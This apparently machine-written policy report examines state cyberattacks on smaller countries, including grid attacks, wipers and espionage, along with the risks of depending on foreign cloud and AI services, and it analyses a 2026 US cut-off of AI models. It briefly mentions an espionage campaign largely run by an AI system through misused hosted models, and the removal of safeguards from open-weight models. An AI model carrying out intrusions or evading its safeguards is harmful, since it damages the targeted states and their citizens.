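# Cyberattacks on Smaller Countries and the Risk of Depending on Foreign AI and Infrastructure

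## The argument and the terms it uses

On 3 January 2026, parts of Caracas lost power while US forces raided the city to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* quotes President Trump as crediting "a certain expertise we have", while Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, points to physical damage at at least three electrical substations. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for every customer worldwide to be sure of complying.

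Both events now figure in a debate about digital dependence, which means reliance on technology or services that people outside a country control and that the country cannot quickly replace. Nearly every country is dependent to some degree. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold nearly two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure (rented computers on which other organisations store data and run programs), according to Duffy's *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*. AI is even more concentrated. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the US has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent. Powerful states have used computer networks to spy on weaker countries and to disrupt them. Officials and researchers cite that history as a warning to countries that rely on foreign cloud services, software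 and AI models.

The Caracas blackout, however, was an attack from outside. US forces cut the power, by whatever mix of code, jamming and bombs, on a grid that Venezuela's own state power company ran. Under the AI order in June, the company that ran the models withdrew them itself because the law of its home state required it to. This report calls that a cut-off, meaning that a supplier withdraws a service, whether by choice or on a government's order. The supplier state is the state whose law binds the supplier. Sometimes a government only has to ask. Tech Policy Press describes how Planet Labs, a satellite imaging company, withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone because the White House asked it to.

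Cyberattacks and dependence on foreign providers also call for different remedies. A country could own every server on its territory and still lose its power grid to a skilled intruder, and even flawless security would not stop a foreign company from closing its account.

Writers on the subject often treat the two dangers as one. Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists the invasion of Venezuela and the demand for Greenland among the reasons allies distrust Washington, then turns to the fear that the US government could force American cloud companies to follow its orders. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by the University of Surrey academics Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), makes the argument most fully. It draws on a similar pair of events: an espionage campaign that an AI system largely ran by itself, and the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski, however, treat the two dangers separately and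 examine how they interact.

### Cyber operations and attribution

A cyber operation is an action through computer networks to spy on, disrupt, damage or influence a target. Espionage copies information, often undetected, and leaves the target's systems working. Disruption stops a system for a time. Destruction leaves a system in need of repair or replacement, for instance after an intruder plants a "wiper", a program that erases data on the machines it reaches. Influence operations try to change what people believe or decide, for instance by publishing stolen emails before an election. Only disruption and destruction are cyberattacks in the strict sense. Newspapers and governments use the word more loosely, so a long list of "cyberattacks" on a country may consist mostly of spying.

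One break-in can serve several of these purposes. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence, timed power cuts in Ukraine to coincide with missile strikes in 2022, then released data-wiping software to add to the damage. The commentary also judges that the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks for intelligence purposes before the January raid. Whether it also used that access to disrupt anything is a separate question, and it is hard for outsiders to tell spying from preparation for disruption until something stops working.

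Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an operation, and a useful one includes its basis and a degree of confidence. Anthropic detected the AI-run espionage campaign on its own service in September 2025 and attributed it "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, blamed the US government for a cyberattack that took down its website in December 2025. The timing fits, since US forces had seized one of its tankers a week earlier, but RUSI notes that independent researchers have not confirmed the accusation. Motive and timing are grounds for suspicion, but confirming it takes technical records, intelligence or an admission, and a victim with old equipment may not have kept the records.

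Cut-offs seldom raise this problem. A day after the event, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

In this report, a "smaller country" is one much weaker than the state acting against it. Some bodies use a similar phrase differently. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) mentions the Forum of Small States, whose 108 members each have fewer than 10 million people. Venezuela and Ukraine are not small by that measure.

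A country can be dependent without being small. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all the others to varying degrees. France and Japan are dependent by this definition. Russia is too, although it has itself attacked Ukraine's grid. It lost access to the main American cloud services when the United States tightened sanctions in 2024.

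### What a country buys from abroad

The "AI stack" is the set of technology layers that must work together for an AI system to produce an answer. There is no agreed number of layers. CSET cites a common five-layer version: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, adds minerals, networks and data, along with the talent and governance that every layer needs. Five layers matter most to a country asking what it buys from abroad and what would happen if the seller stopped supplying it.

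The bottom layer is chips, especially the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Chips already in the country keep working if deliveries stop, but problems begin when they wear out or the country needs more. The next layer is data centres and cloud services. A rented cloud service can stop the day the provider withdraws it, and the customer's data may be stuck inside. The third layer is operating systems and other software. Installed copies usually keep running after a vendor leaves, but they no longer get updates to repair newly found flaws, as has happened to many Russian organisations. The AI models come next, and the top layer is the applications people see, such as a hospital's records system or a bank's fraud alerts. A locally built application may depend on foreign products at every layer below it.

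India, for example, holds some layers and rents others. It has its own public digital services, which reach over a billion people, and Indian developers are building models for the country's many languages. Yet Tanner and colleagues point out that those services run largely on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and that Indian AI work uses large numbers of chips from the American company Nvidia. A country can also depend on foreign technology that it hosts at home. Chinese firms sell governments a package of models and hardware to install on their own premises, and CSET observes that these buyers remain dependent on Chinese technology.

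Western export controls in the Cold War restricted machines and blueprints, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, whereas the June 2026 order restricted access to a service that was already running. A customer keeps any goods that arrived before a government stopped shipments, but loses a service entirely when a government stops it.

For AI models, this depends on who holds the weights. Chatham House, the London think tank, defines weights as the learned parameters that determine how a trained model behaves. They are a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers send requests and get replies over the internet without receiving the weights. The provider can therefore alter the model, record what customers ask of it, or switch it off. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were hosted models.

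The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. No foreign government can switch off a copy that a country runs itself. Many of the best-known open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. ORF Middle East, a policy institute, considers such models good enough for most business uses, at a fraction of the price of American hosted models.

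Using a foreign open model still leaves some dependence. The developer may decide not to publish the next version, or its government may forbid it. Users can also remove the safeguards from the version they have. The largest models, such as Kimi K3 with its 2.8 trillion parameters, need a great deal of hardware. A ministry that runs Kimi K3 on a rented American cloud no longer relies on the model provider for access, but it still relies on the cloud provider. Chatham House rates reliance on foreign open models as significantly better for middle powers than reliance on foreign proprietary ones, but still counts it as a possible dependence.

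### The five premises

Set out in order, the argument has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion.

1. Powerful states use cyber operations to harm smaller ones.
2. Dependence on foreign technology makes that harm easier to inflict or worse to suffer.
3. Supplier states can also do harm by cutting off or exploiting what they supply.
4. AI is becoming a dependence of this kind.
5. So dependent countries should reduce their exposure.

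Premise 1 is a claim about what states have done, so a past attack counts as evidence for it only if it can be attributed to a state. Ransomware attacks in 2022 led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency, but criminals carried them out. The case is therefore evidence of what an attack can do to a small country, but not of what powerful governments are willing to do.

Premise 2 contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that harm is easier to inflict if attackers can get in through the foreign product itself. In a supply-chain attack, for example, an attacker breaks into a software company and reaches its customers through an update they trust. The second is that harm is worse if so much of the country runs on one foreign service that its failure stops everything at once and nobody at home can repair it. Political scientists use "sensitivity" for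 the immediate loss and "vulnerability" for the loss that remains after a country has adjusted as well as it can.

In premise 3, the danger comes from the supplier state itself. Seven months before the AI order, The Japan Times (2025) published the argument that US authorities could compel the three main cloud providers to suspend service as punishment or coercion, because the providers are subject to US law. The supplier state could also exploit the dependence less visibly, by obtaining data. Tanner and colleagues report that governments worry about foreign laws that reach their data and about providers being legally compelled to cooperate. Woodward and Rogoyski connect the risks of suspension and surveillance using Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's work on how states use their position at the hubs of global networks. A state that controls a chokepoint, a part of a network that many users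 need and few parties control, can shut others out of it. It can also watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman named the "panopticon effect".

Supporters of premise 4 start from how few countries can build AI on their own. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* calls this the "N-2 problem" because only two of the world's N states can build every layer of AI themselves, and the rest depend on others who can use that dependence against them. Haefner (2026), in *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, makes the same complaint about companies, whose executives too often pick a model without asking who ultimately controls it. Woodward and Rogoyski add that if attackers use advanced AI to find flaws and write code to exploit them, defenders will need comparable tools. A cut-off could then make cyberattacks worse, because a country would lose the best models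 while its enemies went on using open-weight models, or hosted ones under false pretences, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did.

Premise 5 is a more modest claim than "sovereignty", the word usually attached to it, might suggest. Tanner and colleagues consider control of every layer infeasible for almost any country. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies where it depends on others and spreads the risk among several suppliers and partners. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise advise most states against training the most advanced models, and favour running existing models on secure domestic machines. The "should" in premise 5 also depends on a comparison of costs and risks, so a country can accept premises 1 to 4 and still decide that a foreign cloud, with its risks, is better than the one it could afford to build.

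Premises 3 and 4 would be enough to support the conclusion for a country that no foreign state has ever hacked, since it may still have reason to fear a cut-off. This leaves open why the argument includes the attacks.

On the strongest reading of the argument, past cyberattacks are evidence of what governments are willing to do. Nobody seriously doubts that Washington and Beijing have legal power over the companies on their territory. The usual reassurance is that they would be foolish to use it against customers. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and a government that cut off paying foreigners would hurt its own industry and send the customers elsewhere. On this reading, the record of cyber operations weakens that reassurance, because a government that has disrupted another country's power supply has shown that it will harm civilians there when it has a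 strong enough purpose. If that country also depends on technology the government controls, the government can do such harm more easily, without having to find a software flaw or protect secret access.

Duffy illustrates this shift by quoting a European minister who had always known that depending on American companies was a risk but said, "We never thought the United States would be a threat." On this view, a cut-off can justify precautions even if it is unlikely. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

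The argument links a state's willingness to attack with its means of doing so, and that link is most direct when the attacker is also the supplier. Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine are strong evidence of its willingness, but few countries rent cloud services from Russia. The United States and China both sell AI and infrastructure abroad, and both have been accused of cyber operations against other countries, though some of these accusations are much better supported than others.

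## What states have done to smaller countries through networks

The clearest evidence for premise 1, that powerful states use cyber operations to harm smaller ones, comes from Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, intruders took remote control of three regional electricity distributors, opened circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customer accounts. An account often covers a whole household, so more people than that lost power. The figure comes from *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that draws on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations.

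The companies believe that the intruders obtained genuine passwords and then logged in through remote-access tools. The intruders operated the breakers themselves rather than using an automatic program, and they struck all three companies within half an hour. To slow the repairs, they erased files with a wiper called KillDisk, corrupted communication devices at substations and reportedly scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to switch off. Electricity returned after nearly six hours, according to a US Department of Homeland Security post that ExecutiveGov reported. Two months later the companies were still working under constraints.

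A year later, an attack on one substation in northern Kyiv cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption for roughly an hour. *Industroyer* gives these figures in the case library of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. This time malicious software sent the commands to the breakers. Archer News quotes the national grid operator as saying that its staff switched to manual control and began restoring power within 30 minutes. Marina Krotofil, a researcher who studied the attack, told Archer News that the attackers could have done more damage but apparently had not intended to. Joe Slowik, then at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had intended to do more damage by disabling the relays that protect grid equipment, but had made mistakes.

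The US government blames Russia for both attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024) names the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Official attribution can be slow. CISA did not add Russia to its alert on the 2015 attack until July 2021.

Missiles have since done far more harm to the same grid. The Congressional Research Service describes the effects of the cyberattacks as limited and short. Strikes on substations and transformers left the average Ukrainian household without electricity for a total of five weeks between 10 October and the end of December 2022. Power takes longer to restore after such strikes because large transformers are hard to replace, whereas engineers can close breakers by hand after a cyberattack.

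Poland, a much richer country and a member of NATO, faced a similar attack on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. Intruders sabotaged equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms and tried to wipe the computers of a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They also attacked a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, compares the attacks to arson.

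The intruders entered the farms' systems through firewall devices that were reachable from the internet and required only a password. Many of the controllers behind these devices still had their factory-set passwords. The intruders made some controllers restart endlessly by loading corrupted software onto them, and deleted the files on others. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large heat plant, where suspicious activity went back months, security software blocked the wiper.

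The attackers did more damage at a smaller plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how they moved from a wind farm into a private mobile data network that the grid operator used, and from there into a plant supplying heat to about 50,000 residents. They stopped its steam turbine and water treatment system and locked the controllers with new passwords. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded the backups while the intruders were still inside the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

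Polish and UK officials have described the Polish case very differently. In January, the Polish government (2026) announced that there had been "no blackout or other negative consequences". In July, the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* stated that the attack could have left 500,000 citizens without electricity. The technical reports do not fully support either version. The attackers interrupted one plant, which the Polish government's statement leaves out. CERT Polska gives a figure similar to the UK's for customers who get *heat* from the large plant, and it reports that the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

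The attribution also changed. In January the Slovak security company ESET blamed Sandworm, the GRU unit behind earlier attacks on Ukraine, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia's Sandworm* reported. ESET had studied the malware and the attackers' methods. CERT Polska found this wiper's similarities to Sandworm's too general to prove that Sandworm was responsible. It looked instead at the hijacked servers and routers the attackers had used, which largely matched those of another group, known to security companies as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear.

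In July 2026 the UK and the EU's member states blamed the attack on Poland's grid on Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* notes that Vladimir Putin had called such European allegations baseless a month earlier. Both suspected agencies are Russian, so the case against Russia does not depend on which analysis is right. But respected experts disagreed for six months about which agency was responsible, even though a competent national team had investigated the attack closely.

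### Wiped computers and blocked websites

In July 2022, intruders encrypted and wiped Albanian government computers, only weeks after the state had moved most of its dealings with citizens online. *Cyber-attacks*, a declaration from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), confirms that the attack hit critical infrastructure and public services for people and businesses. US investigators found that the intruders had entered the network about 14 months before the attack.

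Albania and the United States blamed Iran for the attack on the Albanian government's systems, but Iran denied responsibility. The likely motive was Albania's decision to shelter an Iranian opposition group, the Mujahedin-e Khalq. Microsoft, which helped with the investigation, attributed the attack to Iranian state-sponsored groups "with high confidence". It also estimated that the destructive part of the attack had affected less than a tenth of the government's systems. Public services still went down for days, partly because the authorities took systems offline to contain the damage.

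The two oldest cases are the mildest. In late April 2007, Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and for about three weeks floods of junk traffic made the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers hard or impossible to reach. In this kind of attack, called denial of service, thousands of computers, most of them hijacked, send a site more requests than it can answer. The site works again once the traffic stops. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), several of whom are senior Estonian officials, call this the first national-scale cyberattack.

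Estonian ministers accused the Kremlin at the time, but the defence minister later conceded that Estonia had no proof that the Russian government was involved. An Estonian court convicted one person, a student living in Tallinn.

In August 2008, while Russian and Georgian troops were fighting, similar floods of traffic blocked the websites of Georgia's president, ministries and news media. The government lost one of its ways of telling the world about the war and moved some pages to American hosts to get them back online. The US Cyber Consequences Unit, a research institute, concluded in 2009 that civilians had carried out the attacks but that the organisers had known in advance when the Russian military would move. That advance knowledge suggests coordination with the state but does not establish who gave orders.

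Estonia and Georgia are therefore weaker evidence for premise 1 than their fame suggests. They show only that somebody disrupted a small country during a quarrel with Russia, though the timing makes Russian encouragement plausible. Britain set a higher standard when it blamed the GRU for the later attacks on Georgian websites in October 2019 and said it was more than 95 percent confident. Governments seldom give such a number, and the British and EU statements on Poland do not include one.

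### Espionage

Most foreign intruders in government networks aim to read documents unnoticed. On 18 November 2026, Bulgaria announced that hackers had been copying documents from a wide range of government databases since 2021. The Straits Times' *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation* (2026) reports that they copied more than 130 gigabytes, or 62 million pages, including cabinet work and correspondence between ministries. The minister responsible suspected several international hacking groups but said no conclusive evidence tied them to a particular government. The authorities had found no sign that the hackers took citizens' personal data.

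The choice of documents suggests that a state was responsible, since criminals can more easily make money from bank details than from cabinet papers. But this is only an inference from motive, and criminals do sell documents to governments. Bulgaria's experience shows how much an intruder can take from a small state, although it is not a proven case of one state spying on another.

Romania has better evidence than Bulgaria and suffered a much smaller loss. A week before the Bulgarian announcement, the Romanian intelligence agency SRI blamed a group called Turla for an attack on an unnamed government organisation in December 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Romanian intelligence agency says it identified Russian-linked cyber attack* (2026), the attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft operating systems and affected an email service before Romania's cyber centre stopped them. SRI found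 no theft of sensitive data. The day before SRI's statement, ESET had published its own analysis, which described malicious software that picked out emails to and from NATO and the EU.

Like Romania, the EU links Turla to the Russian state. EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the July 2026 EU statement that also covered the Polish attack, says that FSB Centre 16 controls the group. It lists Romania among nine EU countries that Russia has targeted.

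China's operations reach further from home. Czechia blamed a group associated with China's Ministry of State Security for a campaign against the Czech foreign ministry. *Cyber* (2025), from Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, reproduces an EU statement backing Czechia. The public record for the Pacific, South America and much of Asia depends heavily on security companies. ESET's report for October 2025 to March 2026 found China-aligned groups active in Venezuela, Syria and the Gulf states, and its overview of the same period adds Panama and Cambodia.

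Describing a group as "aligned" with a country connects it with that country's interests without identifying an agency that gave the orders, so it is a weaker claim than the Czech government made.

ESET's *APT Activity Report* for April to September 2026 describes a case in Palau, a Pacific state of fewer than 20,000 people. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's name for a skilled group that stays in a network for a long time.) Chinese hackers targeted hotels there rather than the government, which recognises Taiwan. Organised fraud rings increasingly use Palau as a base, and ESET thinks the hackers were probably helping Chinese police pursue them. In Sri Lanka, another group targeted Chinese-speaking people with connections to fraud schemes.

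A foreign power appears to have carried out police work on other countries' territory through their networks, even if the purpose was to catch criminals. The later section on sovereignty covers whether that breaks international law. The case is weak evidence of harm, and a count that gave it the same weight as the Kyiv blackout would be misleading.

### Moldova and Costa Rica

Two further cases had large effects on small countries, though no state has been proven responsible for either. Between 19 and 23 October 2026, hackers sent about 11 million requests to Moldova's online government services and extracted information linked to about 750,000 identification numbers, in a country of about 2.4 million people. *Moldova investigates possible foreign involvement in major government cyberattack* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the information may include health insurance status, disability records,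 photographs, tax debts and bank account numbers. Some of the services had not required users to log in, and the hackers used data from them to extract more from connected systems.

After hackers stole data, Moldova's authorities inspected 82 digital public services and disconnected only those they considered vulnerable, along with more than 30 internal systems and administrative panels. For a time, people could not apply online for construction permits or for permission to import medicines. The government caused this disruption itself while fixing the vulnerabilities.

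The prime minister said that investigators were examining whether foreign states were involved, and a government spokesperson raised the possibility of a wider hybrid campaign. Moldova has accused Russia of many earlier operations, so the suspicion is reasonable. But the stolen records would also be valuable to fraudsters, and the government has warned citizens to expect calls from people pretending to be from their bank.

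The gangs that attacked Costa Rica in 2022 identified themselves because they wanted to be paid. In April a ransomware gang called Conti encrypted systems at the finance ministry and demanded 10 million dollars, later raised to 20 million, which the government refused to pay. Tax and customs platforms stayed offline for about two months, and importers went back to paper forms. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May. At the end of that month a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and staff had to work without digital medical records.

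Conti's attack on Costa Rica lasted longer and affected more people than any of the attacks on Estonia, Albania or Poland. Conti had declared its support for the Russian government two months earlier, but no public evidence shows that Moscow chose the target. The severity of an attack is therefore weak evidence of whether a state was responsible.

State and criminal hacking also overlap. The UK government says that Russian intelligence agencies have tasked criminals with collecting intelligence, and that Russia has spied using passwords stolen with a criminal tool called Lumma Stealer. The same backups help against both states and criminals, so a ministry can ignore the distinction when planning its defences.

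| Case | What the attackers hit | Effect on people | Duration | Who blames whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers lost power | Nearly six hours | The US blames Russia's GRU |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | One substation in Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's consumption lost | About an hour | The US blames Russia's GRU |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | Finance ministry, then health and social security systems | Taxes, customs and medical care disrupted nationwide | About two months for tax and customs | Criminal gangs Conti and Hive; no state blamed |
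| Albania, July 2022 | Government networks | Online public services unavailable; no reliable count | Days | Albania and the US blame Iran; Microsoft agrees with high confidence |
| Poland, December 2025 | 30 or more wind and solar farms, two heat plants, a manufacturer | No customer lost heat or power | One plant briefly interrupted | The UK and EU blame Russia's FSB; ESET had blamed the GRU's Sandworm |
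| Estonia, April–May 2007 | Government, bank and news websites | Many users blocked; no reliable count | About three weeks, on and off | Ministers accused Russia, without proof |
| Georgia, August 2008 | Government and news websites | Many users blocked; no reliable count | Weeks, around the war | Researchers blame civilians with advance notice from Russia's side |
| Moldova, October 2026 | Online public services | Data linked to about 750,000 ID numbers taken | Five days of extraction | Nobody blamed officially |
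| Bulgaria, 2021–2026 | Government databases | 62 million pages copied | About five years | Several hacking groups suspected; no state identified |
| Romania, December 2025 | Email of a government organisation | No theft of sensitive data found | Not published | Romania blames Turla, which the EU links to Russia's FSB |

### Whether the attacks win concessions

Premise 1 requires only that states do harm. Much of the worry about dependence also rests on the assumption that a powerful state could use such harm to get its way. Political scientists call this coercion, which means hurting a government, or threatening to, so that it changes its behaviour.

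The victims in these cases mostly did not change their policies. Estonia did not move the memorial back from the military cemetery. Ukraine continued to resist Russia. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran within two months. Poland supported new sanctions, which the Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) calls the first on such a broad scale. Iran may have gained something small in Albania, where the opposition group it wanted to silence postponed a large conference in the month of the attack, on the government's advice. But the organisers cited threats of terrorism, so the cyberattack was at most one reason among several.

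Studies with larger samples support the same conclusion. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that only 11, or 4 percent, had produced even a temporary political concession, usually when the attacker was also applying other kinds of pressure. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, in *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), compared 1,841 cyberattacks with more than 26,000 acts of violence between 2014 and 2016 and found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the course of fighting in eastern Ukraine.

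Both findings have limits here. Valeriano and Jensen counted only pairs of states with a history of rivalry. Rivals expect the worst of each other and lose face by giving in, so they may be unusually hard to coerce. A small country under pressure from its main trading partner might yield sooner, but the sample offers little evidence about such pairs. Kostyuk and Zhukov studied a war, in which both sides were already suffering much greater harm than a blocked website causes.

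One reason to expect the low success rate is that a coercive threat has to be clear and believable, as Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan point out in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017). But an attacker that describes which power grid it can switch off, and how, helps the victim find and end the intrusion, and one that hides its identity cannot easily make a demand. Governments that want to coerce also often have simpler tools, such as tariffs or troops.

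Lennart Maschmeyer adds a technical reason in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Attackers want an operation to be fast, do serious damage and stay under their control, but improving one of these tends to worsen the others. Serious damage requires months of quiet preparation, and every month adds to the chance of discovery. Maschmeyer studied five major disruptive operations against Ukraine and found that this trade-off limited the value of each. One was NotPetya, a wiper that spread far beyond Ukraine and is discussed in the section on foreign technology.

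Cutting off a service avoids most of these difficulties. The supplier state can say openly what it wants and restore the service once the customer complies. Evidence that hacking rarely works as coercion is therefore a poor reason to think that cutting off technology would fail too.

Other researchers think concessions are the wrong thing to count. *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, argues that states mostly use networks to take things directly, without asking the victim for anything. Many small gains, none of them worth a war, can add up to a change in relative power. In Bulgaria's case, whoever has read five years of letters between its ministries may know its negotiating position on many subjects, an advantage that would not appear in any dataset of concessions. ESET also describes long-running spying on Taiwan's semiconductor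 industry, aimed at knowledge that took others years to acquire.

Raieste and colleagues also argue that a disruptive campaign against a democracy is meant to make the country look broken to its own citizens, and seldom aims to destroy. They describe damage as the means and "the erosion of public trust" as the end. On this view, even a failed attack can serve that end if officials are slow or evasive in explaining it.

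The argument about espionage is stronger than the one about trust. Stolen documents have an obvious use, and states would hardly spend so much on stealing them if they were worthless. The claim about trust is plausible but hard to test, because researchers would have to separate the effect of cyberattacks from everything else that lowers confidence in a government. Estonia is still one of the most digital states in the world after nearly two decades of sustained attacks, which suggests that such attacks do not inevitably erode trust.

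### What never enters the record

All of these counts include only operations that somebody detected and disclosed. The attack on the smaller Polish plant nearly went uncounted. The shutdown happened during maintenance, and staff thought a contractor's engineers had caused it by mistake. They reported it for information only, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew what else had happened that day. The analysis took more than three months and, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, succeeded only because one router ran old software that kept its event logs through a factory reset.

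A country without such a team would probably have recorded the incident as a contractor's error. Bulgaria found its intruders only after installing a new national monitoring system, and Romania waited eleven months to tell the public. The poorest countries, which are least equipped to detect intrusions, may therefore look safer in the data than they are.

The gaps also distort the findings on coercion, in both directions. Some successes are missing because a government that gives in to a secret threat has good reason to keep quiet about it. Many failures are missing too, since researchers rarely see attacks that security software blocks at once. Nobody knows which omission is larger. The incidents that are recorded can also lack detail. *A compromise causes a power outage in Kiev, Ukraine*, an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker of state-sponsored incidents, lists the victim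 government's reaction as "Unknown", even though the attack is one of the best-studied cyberattacks.

The accusations on record are also uneven. In the cases above, other governments formally blame only Russia, Iran and China. Much of the public evidence comes from Western governments, which have little reason to expose their allies, and from security companies whose customers are largely Western. ESET, for example, publishes only part of what it sells to subscribers. The United States has also carried out operations against weaker countries. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the program that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site before it was discovered in 2010. Reporters have used officials' accounts to trace it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally acknowledged it.

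This is the most inconvenient gap for countries that rent their cloud services and AI models from American companies, and it helps explain why the blackout in Caracas has attracted so much attention.

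## The Caracas blackout of January 2026

The US government has said more about the Caracas blackout than it has about Stuxnet, but not enough to establish what caused it. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the fullest official account at a press conference a few hours after the raid. According to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026), President Trump gave the order shortly before midnight, Caracas time. More than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases on land and at sea. Helicopters carried the assault force towards the coast 100 feet above the water. As the helicopters approached, Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies began "layering different effects" to open a path for them. Closer to Caracas, aircraft attacked the air defences with conventional weapons.

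AFP's *What we know about the US attacks on Venezuela* (2026) reports that the first explosions in Caracas came shortly before 2 a.m. US helicopters reached Maduro's compound on the Fuerte Tiuna military base at 2:01, came under fire and fired back. By 4:29 the force was back over the sea with Maduro and his wife on board.

Parts of Caracas lost power during the night. According to the security company Truesec, the internet monitor NetBlocks recorded a loss of connectivity that coincided with the power cuts. This is evidence of an outage independent of either government's account, but it does not show what caused the outage.

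### What US officials have said

Trump claimed credit for the blackout within hours, saying that a "certain expertise" had turned off the lights. His remark is good evidence that the blackout was intentional, but weak evidence of how it was caused. "Expertise" could also describe pilots knowing which substation to shoot at, and three weeks later Trump credited a secret weapon with disabling Venezuelan equipment, as Associated Press' *‘The Discombobulator. I’m not allowed to talk about it’* (2026) reported. Caine chose his words more carefully and did not mention the power grid, so the "effects" he referred to could have been radar jamming.

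The claim that hackers cut the power comes from unnamed officials. The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times' first reconstruction, attributes it to people briefed on the operation. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* summarises a more detailed Times report from mid-January, in which officials said that US hackers had switched off the power and could restore it within minutes. Most residents noticed little, but some neighbourhoods near the base had no electricity for up to 36 hours. The officials also said that cyberattacks had interfered with air defence radar.

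Goodin (2026), in *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, does not treat the matter as settled and says the longer outage lasted three days. Caution is reasonable because outsiders cannot check what officials heard in a briefing, though those officials may know a great deal. RUSI also points out that some in Washington may want to show off American cyber power.

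Officials who spoke under their own names said less. Cyber Command told Axios that it was "proud to support" the operation, which could mean anything from spying to sabotage. In late January, Brigadier General Ryan Messer told senators that the Joint Staff had set up a "non-kinetic effects cell", a team that works hacking, jamming and similar methods into military plans from the start. Messer and the Pentagon's cyber policy chief would not discuss specific capabilities in open session, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*. Nextgov/FCW's *US developed ‘non-kinetic’ cell ahead of Venezuela mission to push cyber operations* (2026) states as fact that cyber effects targeted the city's power grid, but gives no source.

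In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the new head of Cyber Command praised staff for integrating "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission in Venezuela. In military usage, an effect is something done to an opponent's systems, so Rudd was describing more than espionage, though the statement does not mention electricity. Senators on the armed services committee probably know more. In April, Senator Jack Reed said that they had heard about the operation's cyber activities in private (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026).

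In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that cyber operations had built the "flawless intelligence picture" that allowed special forces to seize Maduro within four minutes of landing. *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) calls this the most public acknowledgement so far of the role digital tools played. *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* (Otto, 2026) notes that Ellis gave no details of methods or sources. He credited hacking with finding Maduro but did not say it caused the blackout in Caracas.

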